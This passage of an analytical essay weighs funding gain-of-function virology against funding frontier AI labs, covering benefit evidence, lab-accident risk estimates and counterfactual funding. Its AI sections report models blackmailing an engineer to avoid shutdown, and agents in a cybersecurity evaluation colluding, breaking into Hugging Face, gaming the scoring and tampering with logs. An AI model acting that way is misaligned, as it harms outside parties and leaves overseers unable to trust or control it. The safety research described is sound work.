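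The sources disagreed partly about what should count as contributing to a vaccine. Some gave the research credit for adding to a body of knowledge that vaccine developers later used, while others gave it credit only if developers had used the particular experiment. Almost any study of a virus meets the first standard, but very little basic research meets the second. A funder needs to know how much worse off the developers would have been without the experiment, which neither standard measures.

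GAO also defined the research broadly, as anything that changes a microorganism's traits in ways that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. One source's example of a practical benefit was a vaccine designed to spread by itself among wild animals and stop diseases such as Ebola before they reach people. GAO counted it, though it is very different from making H5N1 airborne. So an expert who agreed that research under this definition had produced vaccines may not have meant the experiments that started the dispute.

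This evidence is weak because eight experts are not a representative sample, and GAO chose four of them because they had written articles in its literature search, so the interviews and the literature overlap. The review also records opinions and does not measure benefits. Still, almost fifteen years after the ferret experiments became public, their supporters should be able to name a vaccine or treatment that clearly depended on them if the work is as necessary as they say, and GAO found no example that both sides accept.

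The case for surveillance has probably become stronger since 2014. An H5N1 strain in American dairy cattle shows signs of adapting to mammals, and researchers are searching it for changes that might help it spread among people. By December 2025, officials had confirmed 41 human cases since 2024 linked to dairy herds. Two of GAO's sources credited the ferret experiments with showing what kinds of change to look for. That is a real use, close to the one the experiments' supporters had promised. No one yet knows whether looking for these changes will give enough warning to stop an outbreak.

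### How scientists answered the 2026 ban

The US Government policy of July 2026 rests on the judgement that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks. According to a footnote, some of the research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and reviewers must weigh that benefit against the harm. The policy still permits the development of essential medical products. It also does not restrict most purely computational work, which is one of the alternatives Lipsitch and Galvani had recommended.

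ASM (2026), formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, replied nine days later that the policy's definitions were too broad and the penalties high. It argued that the resulting ban on "swaths of research" would make the country less prepared for infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead. Hospital infection specialists made similar arguments in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). One, Shahbaz Salehi, called continued research on the most threatening pathogens essential to prevention.

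Even some supporters of tighter rules had doubts about the wording. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

Before the ban, Rasmussen, Gronvall and Lowen (2024) had made a larger claim, that decades of research had delivered COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's identification. When NIH's new leaders later called the country's approach to pandemic preparedness a catastrophic failure, the virologist Angela Rasmussen replied in *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed*. She noted that the agency's Vaccine Research Center could start work on an mRNA vaccine on 10 January 2020.

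Most of these replies are good defenses of virology in general, but they don't show which part of it the COVID-19 vaccines depended on, or whether the country could have had the vaccines without making any virus more dangerous. The stronger argument against the ban is that its definitions are vague. If officials apply it too widely, it could stop work like that in the first four rows of the Gryphon table, which is hard to replace and was never the main worry. But clearer definitions would fix this, so the argument gives little support to the disputed experiments themselves.

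### Whether AI safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic made a similar argument about AI in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, which argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having two models debate a question in front of a judge, work only with capable models, and researchers need large models to test how a method's effects change as models grow. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research that requires large models may speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe.

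In this argument, frontier models have two roles. A frontier model can be the *subject* of safety research, when researchers look for its faults or try to correct them, or a *tool* that helps them study or correct another model. Researchers need access to the strongest model if only that model shows the fault they want to study, but they can often rent a good assistant. By 2026 there were enough results to see which role mattered in which cases.

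Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, mainly used a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, as a tool. Five AI agents running on it worked at a time on one known fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it for about half an hour on a small model that anyone can download, received a score and tried again. The small models had between two and seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The rules forbade training a small model to copy a stronger one.

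The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, the best method closed 26% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants, the best method closed 96%. The gains carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

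The best methods also beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher cost $150. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used agents in the same way to study how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and their agents also outperformed people.

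In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable frontier model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The measure covered only those ten faults. An outside researcher could not have run this experiment, because it required a partly trained model from inside the company.

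The study depended on having a test for each fault. The researchers acknowledge that some faults have no test, either because they are new at the frontier or because they seemed too minor in weaker models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how agents that took over research people find hard to check could produce convincing but mistaken evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. So cheap agents and small models reduce the need for frontier models mainly where researchers already know what they are looking for.

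### A fault found at the frontier and fixed behind it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces one fault from discovery to repair. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional workplace dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The safety training for Claude 4, then Anthropic's frontier model family, had consisted mostly of conversations. That had been enough for chatbots but did not prepare a model to act on its own with tools.

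The team first trained a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Across three such tests, this reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of why the good behaviour was right lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of examples lowered it to about 1%. The team then trained the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas. This worked as well as the larger set of examples while using a twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit.

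Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were no longer frontier models by May 2026. Anthropic therefore discovered the fault in a frontier model, but did most of the repair work without experimenting on one or using one as a tool. It has since used the methods on all its production models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The researchers had no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models grow.

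Fixes may not carry over reliably. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

| Work | Role of the frontier model | What the researchers studied or tried to correct |
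|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main study | Tool | Ten known faults in small open models |
| Chen and colleagues, further experiment | Tool and subject | The same faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, discovery | Subject | Blackmail and similar behaviour in Claude 4 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, most repair experiments | Neither | The same behaviour in older Claude models |
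| Lindsey | Subject | The effects of alignment training on Claude |

These results support only part of Anthropic's early argument. Researchers can develop many fixes on small or old models, at little cost and without making anything more dangerous. They still need recent models to find faults that weaker ones do not have and to check whether a fix works where it matters. Lindsey's finding makes that check more important, because a method that works on a small model may have little effect on a large one.

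But a safety researcher's need for a frontier model does not mean that a safety-motivated funder has to pay to build one. Anyone can rent a released model or download an open one. Retraining a company's strongest model for an experiment requires the company's cooperation, and a funder might reasonably pay to get it. This argument for funding is narrower than the claim that all serious safety research must happen at the frontier, and it covers all five rows of the table only if one company would refuse to let outsiders do what it allows its own staff to do.

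### "AI gain-of-function" research

Some safety researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive or disobey so they can study how this happens and test ways of detecting it. Critics have noticed that virologists gave the same reasons for making H5N1 more transmissible. A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, tries to define the parallel. It distinguishes capabilities, which people want AI systems to have, from functions that "no sane person wants" them to have. One such function is a system's ability to tell whether it is still being tested or is out in the real world.

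The post then sets out a dilemma. If nobody builds such functions, nobody can test defences against them, and researchers would have to get everything right the first time. For example, to check whether a detector can find the abilities an AI would need to take power, someone may have to build parts of them. But building them could let something dangerous leak, for instance if code that a researcher puts online ends up in the training data of future models. A commenter replied that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, and that what matters is how dangerous the new function is.

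Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that many of these experiments carry no risk from escape comparable to that of gain-of-function research. His main example is a weak model that learns to get the better of a weak overseer, either another model or a simple set of checks. If the weak model got out, it could not take power from people, because it is no more capable than models that are already widely available. An engineered virus, by contrast, reproduces, so a single infected worker could start a pandemic. Christiano considers the AI experiments close to essential for progress, and thinks that seeing a weak model turn on its overseer after a long record of good behaviour would persuade many sceptical researchers.

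He doesn't extend this defence to everything. Training a strong model on tasks similar to dangerous ones, to find out how close it is to being able to do the dangerous ones, has real risks. He thinks researchers can keep these risks fairly low and that never checking would be worse, but he wants people to weigh the risks and benefits case by case. He also supports outside oversight, because researchers become attached to their own work and the people least worried about a risk are the most likely to take it.

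Critics have a second objection, which his point about escape doesn't answer. A small model may misbehave only because the experimenters set it up to, while a powerful one might fail for different reasons or not at all. People would then learn little about the powerful model from fixing the small one. Lipsitch and Galvani had similar doubts about ferrets. Christiano accepts that such failures can occur in weak models without being inevitable in strong ones, but still expects the examples to help researchers detect and correct the problem.

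The comparison with virology also depends on what would happen if researchers did nothing. Engineering a strain can create a danger that would otherwise not exist. Many people worried about AI, however, expect ordinary commercial training to produce misaligned models. If they are right, a small misaligned model built for research is a weaker copy of something companies are likely to produce anyway. This defence does not apply to traits that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce, such as a wish to cause suffering for its own sake.

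### Why this does not settle the case for funding a lab

Even someone who finds Christiano's answer convincing can oppose funding a frontier lab, because his argument depends on the model being weak. A frontier lab tries to make its models ever stronger, which makes their escape or misuse more dangerous. It also intends to release them to millions of customers, so people could misuse them without a leak.

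A reviewer can judge an experiment on a small model in isolation, as with an NIH virology project, and the researchers can delete the model afterward. A lab's general budget pays for this year's model and helps to prepare the next, more capable one, and each new model may have faults that nobody has looked for yet. Safety research at the frontier therefore always has something new to study, so it looks permanently necessary, although the lab's own progress creates part of the need.

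Chen and colleagues' agents needed about half an hour on one chip for each attempt with a small model, so a funder could also pay for many such experiments at a university or a non-profit without paying for any capability work. To show that funding a lab is a better use of the money, supporters of that funding would have to estimate how much more safety research they would get from the lab's unreleased models, and weigh that against the danger of building them sooner.

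## How well the added risk can be estimated

To weigh dangerous work against its benefits, a funder needs some idea of how much risk it adds. The critics' second premise is that it adds a great deal. For the bird flu experiments, two researchers' estimates of the added risk differ by a factor of about 40 million. Both started from the same government accident reports, so the gap comes from the researchers' other assumptions.

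### From four infections to a pandemic

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) defended the White House's new funding pause and made an illustrative estimate of the risk from flu viruses that researchers had made both deadly and likely to spread among people. They multiplied the probability of a disaster by its consequences, as insurers do.

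They began with the accident rate. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories handling "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins under special federal controls, reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels. The laboratories operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

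In one simulation, an infected worker's infection had a 10 to 20% chance of spreading widely, and simpler models gave chances from 5 to 60%. To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of the world's seven billion people, the same share as in past flu pandemics. The share of infected people who die could be as high as 60%, roughly the rate among known human cases of H5N1, or as low as 1% if the virus had become much milder.

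| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 20 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.6 million |

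The multiplication is correct, allowing for rounding. At the low end, seven billion times 24% times 1% is about 17 million, which rounds to 20 million, and 0.01% of 20 million is 2,000. At the high end, seven billion times 38% times 60% is 1.6 billion, and 0.1% of that is 1.6 million. The article originally gave the death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion, which a 2015 erratum corrected. The mistake was detectable from the article's own figures, because 0.01% of 2 million is 200, not 2,000.

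Whatever the average, nearly all laboratory-years would pass without any deaths. Even at the high rate, a laboratory would have about a 90% chance of operating for a century without starting a pandemic. Both sides would therefore predict a clean record.

The range is also very wide, mostly because the fatality rate varies sixtyfold. Better accident records would not reduce that variation, because nobody can measure how deadly an engineered virus is in people unless it infects them.

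Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be wrong in either direction. The figures might be too high because most of this work takes place in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires, and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They might be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include time at laboratories of other safety levels, but the calculation leaves out infections there, and because laboratories in some other countries may have weaker standards. A separate record from the NIH infectious disease institute's level 3 laboratories showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or a risk of about 1% per full-time worker per year.

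### How Fouchier reached a million years

Ron Fouchier, whose team had made one of the ferret-transmissible viruses, replied the next month in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that historical averages ignored the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. He estimated that someone there would catch a virus under study less than once in a million years, and that an infection would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years.

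He started from the same federal reports. None of the infections in them involved a virus, so he took the rate of viral infections to be below one in 70,000 worker-years. He then lowered that rate for each precaution, assuming that ten people had access to the laboratory. The table shows how each change widens the gap between his estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about | Where the number comes from |
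|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, per worker instead of per laboratory | 14 | Federal accident reports |
| Extra containment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 | Effectiveness of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Giving antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients |
| Infected staff giving off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
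| Quarantine | 100 | Assumes at most one contact instead of about 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets instead of people | 2 | Assumption |
| All of these together | 40 million | |

The last four rows before the total multiply to 100,000, but there is some direct evidence for the drugs. The three largest assumed factors (10, 100 and 100) also multiply to 100,000. Without them, the two sides would differ by a factor of about 400, which is still large but much easier to argue about.

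In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to almost every row. Fouchier had excluded bacterial infections but counted the years worked by bacterial laboratories, which made the infection rate look lower than it was. He also took zero recorded infections in a given number of years as proof that the rate was below one divided by that number. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by that number.

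This rule also shows how little a good safety record proves. Fouchier pointed out that no one had recorded a laboratory infection in a decade of flu transmission studies. If six laboratories had each worked for all ten years, giving 60 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 5% per laboratory per year. A decade without a recorded infection is therefore compatible with Fouchier's estimate, with Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and with a risk considerably higher than either.

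The adjustment for vaccines and drugs may count the same protection twice, since many workers in the historical record already had vaccines or prompt treatment. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccination and drugs together would make an infected person perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection early. Quarantine also depends on someone noticing the infection.

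Their most damaging objection was that an accident can happen outside the laboratory that takes the precautions. In three incidents that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently disclosed, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Airtight cabinets in that laboratory do not protect people in the one that receives the material, who may be unvaccinated and have no reason to suspect an exposure. One such mistake defeats several precautions at once, so multiplying their separate effects underestimates the risk.

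Fouchier also claimed that ferret-adapted viruses would probably spread less well in people. That would lower the risk but also weaken the case for the research, because the experiments were supposed to show which natural viruses might threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of the ferret strains were dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms. Defenders of the research have to use the same assumption about how well ferret results apply to people when they estimate both its benefits and its risks.

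### Klotz's reply

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument. Klotz multiplied that rate, a one-in-a-million chance of an infection per laboratory-year, by a 10% chance of a pandemic and 140 million deaths. The result is 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year, or 4,200 across 30 laboratories working for ten years. At the historical infection rate of 0.2%, the same calculation would give 28,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

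Klotz observed that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project with 14 potential deaths a year. The comparison leaves out any lives the research might save, but it shows that this kind of risk is far beyond what medical research normally allows, even when the chance of an accident is tiny.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, disputed the figure of 30 laboratories, saying that just over a handful had done such work, all with rigorous precautions. Counting fewer laboratories would lower the total but not the 14 deaths a year. That estimate depends on the 10% chance of spread, which Fouchier put at no more than about one in 100,000. Using his figure would reduce the 14 deaths a year to roughly one death every 700 years.

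He conceded three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: the factor of 10 for his laboratory's extra precautions was an assumption that needed further analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. He added that many of these arguments apply equally to natural pathogens, which laboratories study all the time.

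Fouchier was right that a national average is a poor guide to an unusually careful laboratory. But his final figure is not believable, because it requires near certainty that nobody has overlooked a way for the virus to get out. When a calculated risk is this small, the chance that the calculation is wrong matters more than its result. Suppose a funder gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate a 1% chance of being right and otherwise treats the risk as zero. The average is then one pandemic per million laboratory-years, with 20 expected deaths per laboratory-year. That pandemic probability is still more than 30,000 times the one Fouchier calculated.

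### Why the official study compared risks

The study that NIH commissioned from Gryphon Scientific was supposed to replace such rough calculations. It took eight months and cost $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Besides looking at benefits, the team modelled accidents and considered theft, sabotage and the misuse of published results.

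The accident model followed a virus from the laboratory to the world in three stages:

- Fault trees, which set out the combinations of human mistakes and equipment failures that could let a pathogen out, gave the chance of an infection. The team interviewed laboratory staff to fill gaps in the literature.
- An outbreak model simulated how the first few infections might die out or spread, taking public health measures into account, and gave the chance that an outbreak would escape local control.
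- Larger population models estimated illness and deaths if the virus spread internationally.

At each stage, the team compared a modified virus with its unmodified relative. In one example, Casagrande considered a modified seasonal flu strain that was two to three times as likely to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people worldwide. Multiplying these figures gives a risk 20 to 30 times that of the original strain.

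That ratio stays the same whether laboratory workers make a serious mistake once a decade or once a century, provided they are equally careful with both viruses. Gryphon had almost no data on how often people in biology laboratories make mistakes, so comparing the viruses removed much of the uncertainty. It couldn't give a well-supported figure for absolute risk, although that was part of its brief.

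Gryphon found that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. Modifying a virus often raised the risk, usually to a level below that of the worst natural pandemic strain but sometimes above it. Gryphon also concluded that deliberate acts deserved as much consideration as accidents, because someone infected in secret would not be monitored as a laboratory worker would.

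Even these comparisons depended on the chosen benchmark. Gryphon first used the 1918 pandemic virus as its worst natural case, but replaced it within weeks because exposure to the 2009 pandemic strain had given people some protection against it. The new benchmark changed how risky the same experiments looked by comparison. Casagrande called any such choice of strain arbitrary unless regulators first decided how much risk they would allow. He asked whether it made sense to refuse to fund work on a modified virus while funding work down the hall on a more dangerous natural one.

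### How others turned the comparison into a death toll

Gryphon did offer a tentative absolute estimate for seasonal flu. It knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years, but assumed for illustration that three had gone unrecorded. On that assumption, the laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) used a draft of the study to estimate the danger from engineered bird flu. He scaled the three assumed infections down for a better-protected laboratory, applied Gryphon's 0.4% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, and assumed 90 million deaths. This gave about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year. He thought that a single infected researcher could start a pandemic without the local outbreak Gryphon treated as an intermediate step, and that the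 true number might therefore be 50 times higher.

Sixteen is close to the 14 he had got from Fouchier's infection rate, but the two results do not confirm each other. The infection rate he took from Gryphon was 45 times Fouchier's, and this happened to be offset by Gryphon's lower chance of spread, which was a twenty-fifth of the 10% he had used before.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) read Gryphon's work as implying a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic. It doubled those figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied them by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research took place in the United States, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. The accident rate behind this range was partly a guess, which a reader who sees only the range could easily miss.

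### The missing accident data

Gryphon's researchers Ritterson and Casagrande later wrote about what they had been unable to find in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), where they described human error as the dominant part of the risk. Most routes to an infection begin with someone spilling or dropping something, or pricking a finger, and people often make an accident worse by not reporting it. In one of Gryphon's scenarios, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail.

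Yet the team found only one source that had directly measured human error in a biological setting, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. The team borrowed most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Earlier public risk assessments had either left out human error or given every kind of mistake the same probability.

The United States also had no comprehensive record of accidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories, or even a reliable count of the laboratories. The partial federal record that Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier all used contains 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. The infections were not viral, so they provide little evidence about a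 virus that researchers have chosen for its ability to spread.

Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national reporting system like the one in aviation. In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed near Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people, weeks after a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided an accident with the same cause. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a system that let crews report mistakes without blame. Accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their early-1970s level, though safer aircraft and better training could account for much of the drop.

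They suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and accident tracking, about a thousandth of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute. The obstacles were partly social. Laboratories feared bad press, and nobody had agreed on what counted as an incident, so a laboratory that reported everything might look more dangerous than one that hid its mistakes. Solving these problems seems easier than predicting the fatality rate of a new virus, and it would make laboratories safer even if people still disagreed about the absolute risk.

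### The evidence on AI

An AI funder has no record comparable to those 2,044 laboratory-years. Much of the evidence comes from the developers, who test their models, describe how the models might cause a catastrophe and argue that the chance is small. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says that Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 considers three threats: models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, models automating research and development, and models helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Only the first has a fairly formal risk model. Anthropic rated that risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

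Outsiders have checked some of these arguments. In its February report, Anthropic also argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section using unpublished material from Anthropic and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. An assessor can doubt the argument for a low risk and still think the risk is low.

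For a funder, the reason behind a risk rating matters more than the rating. A virologist could rate a strain safe because it cannot spread among people, but that rating would not justify funding work to make it spread. Likewise, if today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, capability work steadily removes the reason for calling them safe. A low risk rating on those grounds would offer some reassurance about the models it covered, but hardly any about the models that new funding would help build.

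A funder also can't tell from a rating of "low" how much a grant would speed up AI development or how much harm each lost month would do. A company's risk report could be entirely right about its current models without including either estimate.

### A safety test that did harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

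Greenblatt wrote in his summary of the findings that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The test was supposed to measure a danger, but it harmed an outside company. Virologists face the same problem when they test whether a virus could become more transmissible by making it so. Testing AI models may still do more good than harm, since the likely alternative is to use or release them without knowing what they can do. But a funder should count the risk of the tests as well as the information they provide.

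It also bears on Fouchier's way of calculating. Someone who assumed that 1,200 agents were contained independently might have multiplied the small chances of each containment failing and concluded that a joint attack was practically impossible. Once the agents could communicate, their containment was no longer independent. Similarly, in the CDC incidents, one mistaken belief about a sample was enough to bypass all the equipment meant to contain it. But many of these agents worked together to find a weakness, which a virus does not do.

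Nobody can estimate an accident rate from a single incident, because nobody knows how many comparable tests ended without trouble, how many smaller incidents went unnoticed, or what fraction of such break-ins could lead to a catastrophe. METR responded by calling for independent investigations into the causes of serious AI misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that investigators would establish what safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation might take weeks or months.

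Such investigations would do for AI some of what Ritterson and Casagrande wanted for biology. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the only attempt so far to look across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. The assessment covered one month, which is a start on a common record but far short of 2,044 years.

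### What the numbers can decide

| Evidence | Pathogen research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past accidents | Incomplete counts over many years | A few investigated incidents |
| Natural baseline | A flu pandemic about every 30 years | None |
| Model of harm | Infection, outbreak, pandemic, with data from past outbreaks | Several possible routes, with no past catastrophe to check them against |

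Virology has better evidence than AI in every row, yet its experts still could not agree on the absolute risk. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concluded that the known events point to a clear but small risk from laboratory accidents. It also warned that a review of past events misses the dangers of new kinds of research. That limitation is more serious for AI because each generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not.

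The estimates are most useful for comparing projects. Analysts can use Gryphon's method to identify which experiments add the most danger to an existing virus, and therefore which ones need better containment or a safer substitute. Fouchier's list of precautions is also useful for comparing laboratories, even if his final probability is not, because a laboratory that takes them is very likely safer than one that doesn't. Casagrande himself thought relative risks could help people choose extra safety measures, but not decide whether the research was worth the risk overall.

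Judging a whole programme requires comparing the pandemics it might cause with those it might prevent. A flu pandemic every 30 years means a chance of about 3.3% a year. If ten laboratories do the disputed work, they add 0.1 to 1 percentage point to that chance on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. If an escaped virus would be as deadly as a natural one, the research would have to reduce expected deaths from natural pandemics by 3% to 30% to break even. On Fouchier's figures, almost any reduction would be enough.

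A 3% reduction is conceivable if the research occasionally led to an earlier vaccine. A claim of a 30% reduction would need far stronger evidence of benefits than anything GAO found, and if the engineered virus were deadlier than natural strains, the research would have to achieve an even larger reduction. Without an estimate of the lives saved, even someone who accepts one side's accident figures cannot tell whether the programme does net good or net harm, unless those figures are Fouchier's. The critics' second premise is still reasonable for the riskiest experiments, since even a small chance of a pandemic is a large risk, but it does not establish net harm on its own.

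Evaluators can make comparisons in AI too, for example by testing whether a new model is better at hacking than the models people can already use. But the baseline changes with every release, so if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each comparison will look reassuring while the total danger keeps growing. A funder who pays for several years of a lab's work should therefore also compare the models it expects at the end of that period with those that existed when the funding began.

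## Whether the work would have been funded anyway

A funder is responsible only for the added risk that its own money caused. The critics' third premise is that the money would not have come anyway, which defenders usually dispute. In virology, they argue that nature would sooner or later produce the same pathogen. In AI, they argue that another investor would have paid or that another lab would have done the same work.

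### Nature as the replacement

A particular engineered virus might not have arisen in nature for centuries, if ever, even though viruses mutate constantly and an animal flu virus occasionally becomes a pandemic strain. A virus can change in an enormous number of ways, and natural selection favours the changes that help it in the animals it infects now. Even in Selgelid's hypothetical case, where the benefits of the research narrowly outweighed its risks, H5N1 had only a 10% chance of evolving into a pandemic strain, so nine times out of ten an escape would start a pandemic that would not have happened naturally.

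It is also a mistake to count natural evolution in the replacement share rather than in the background risk. When one investor drops out, another can take their place, but a virus in wild birds evolves at the same rate whether or not NIH pays for an experiment. Suppose a strain has a 1% chance of emerging naturally in a given year and a 0.1% chance of escaping from a laboratory. Stopping the experiment lowers the total from about 1.1% to 1%, because the natural risk stays the same.

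One exception is a natural pandemic that comes first and leaves people immune, so that a later escape does less damage. That would matter only if the natural strain were likely to emerge soon. Otherwise, a higher chance of natural emergence increases the benefits of the research, because there is more to gain from preparing for it.

### What another backer would have to look like

The claim that investors would have paid anyway could be true, but it is too vague to check without details of who would have paid, how much, when and on what terms. If another backer would have provided the same money eight months later, the grant may still have put the recipient up to eight months ahead.

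The best evidence would be a firm offer of other funding that the recipient turned down. What happened when another donor left is also useful evidence. The AI industry's wealth today is poor evidence, because investors who rushed in after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 might have had no interest in 2017.

Anyone who claims that another lab would have done the work also has to say how much later. Karnofsky has made a version of this claim, guessing that OpenAI is probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would exist in its place. But in 2017, Open Philanthropy thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met its criteria, and that a third lab, Vicarious, might. With so few candidates, the claim needs evidence that one of them was pursuing the same line of research, and of how far behind it was.

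### OpenAI's money in 2017

OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show $130.5 million for 2016 to 2019. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 22 or 23% of the total, depending on the source. The table compares each instalment with the filings, assuming the money arrived on schedule.

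| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end | $10 million as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million | (no grant yet) |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million | 30% |

Spending by the non-profit fell in 2019 probably because OpenAI set up a profit-making arm that March, which could take money from investors.

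So the grant was a large part of the budget, and OpenAI had little to spare. Without the 2017 instalment, and if nothing else had changed, OpenAI would have ended that year about $3 million in the red. To avoid that, it would have had to spend less or raise more, and the replacement share depends on which it would have done.

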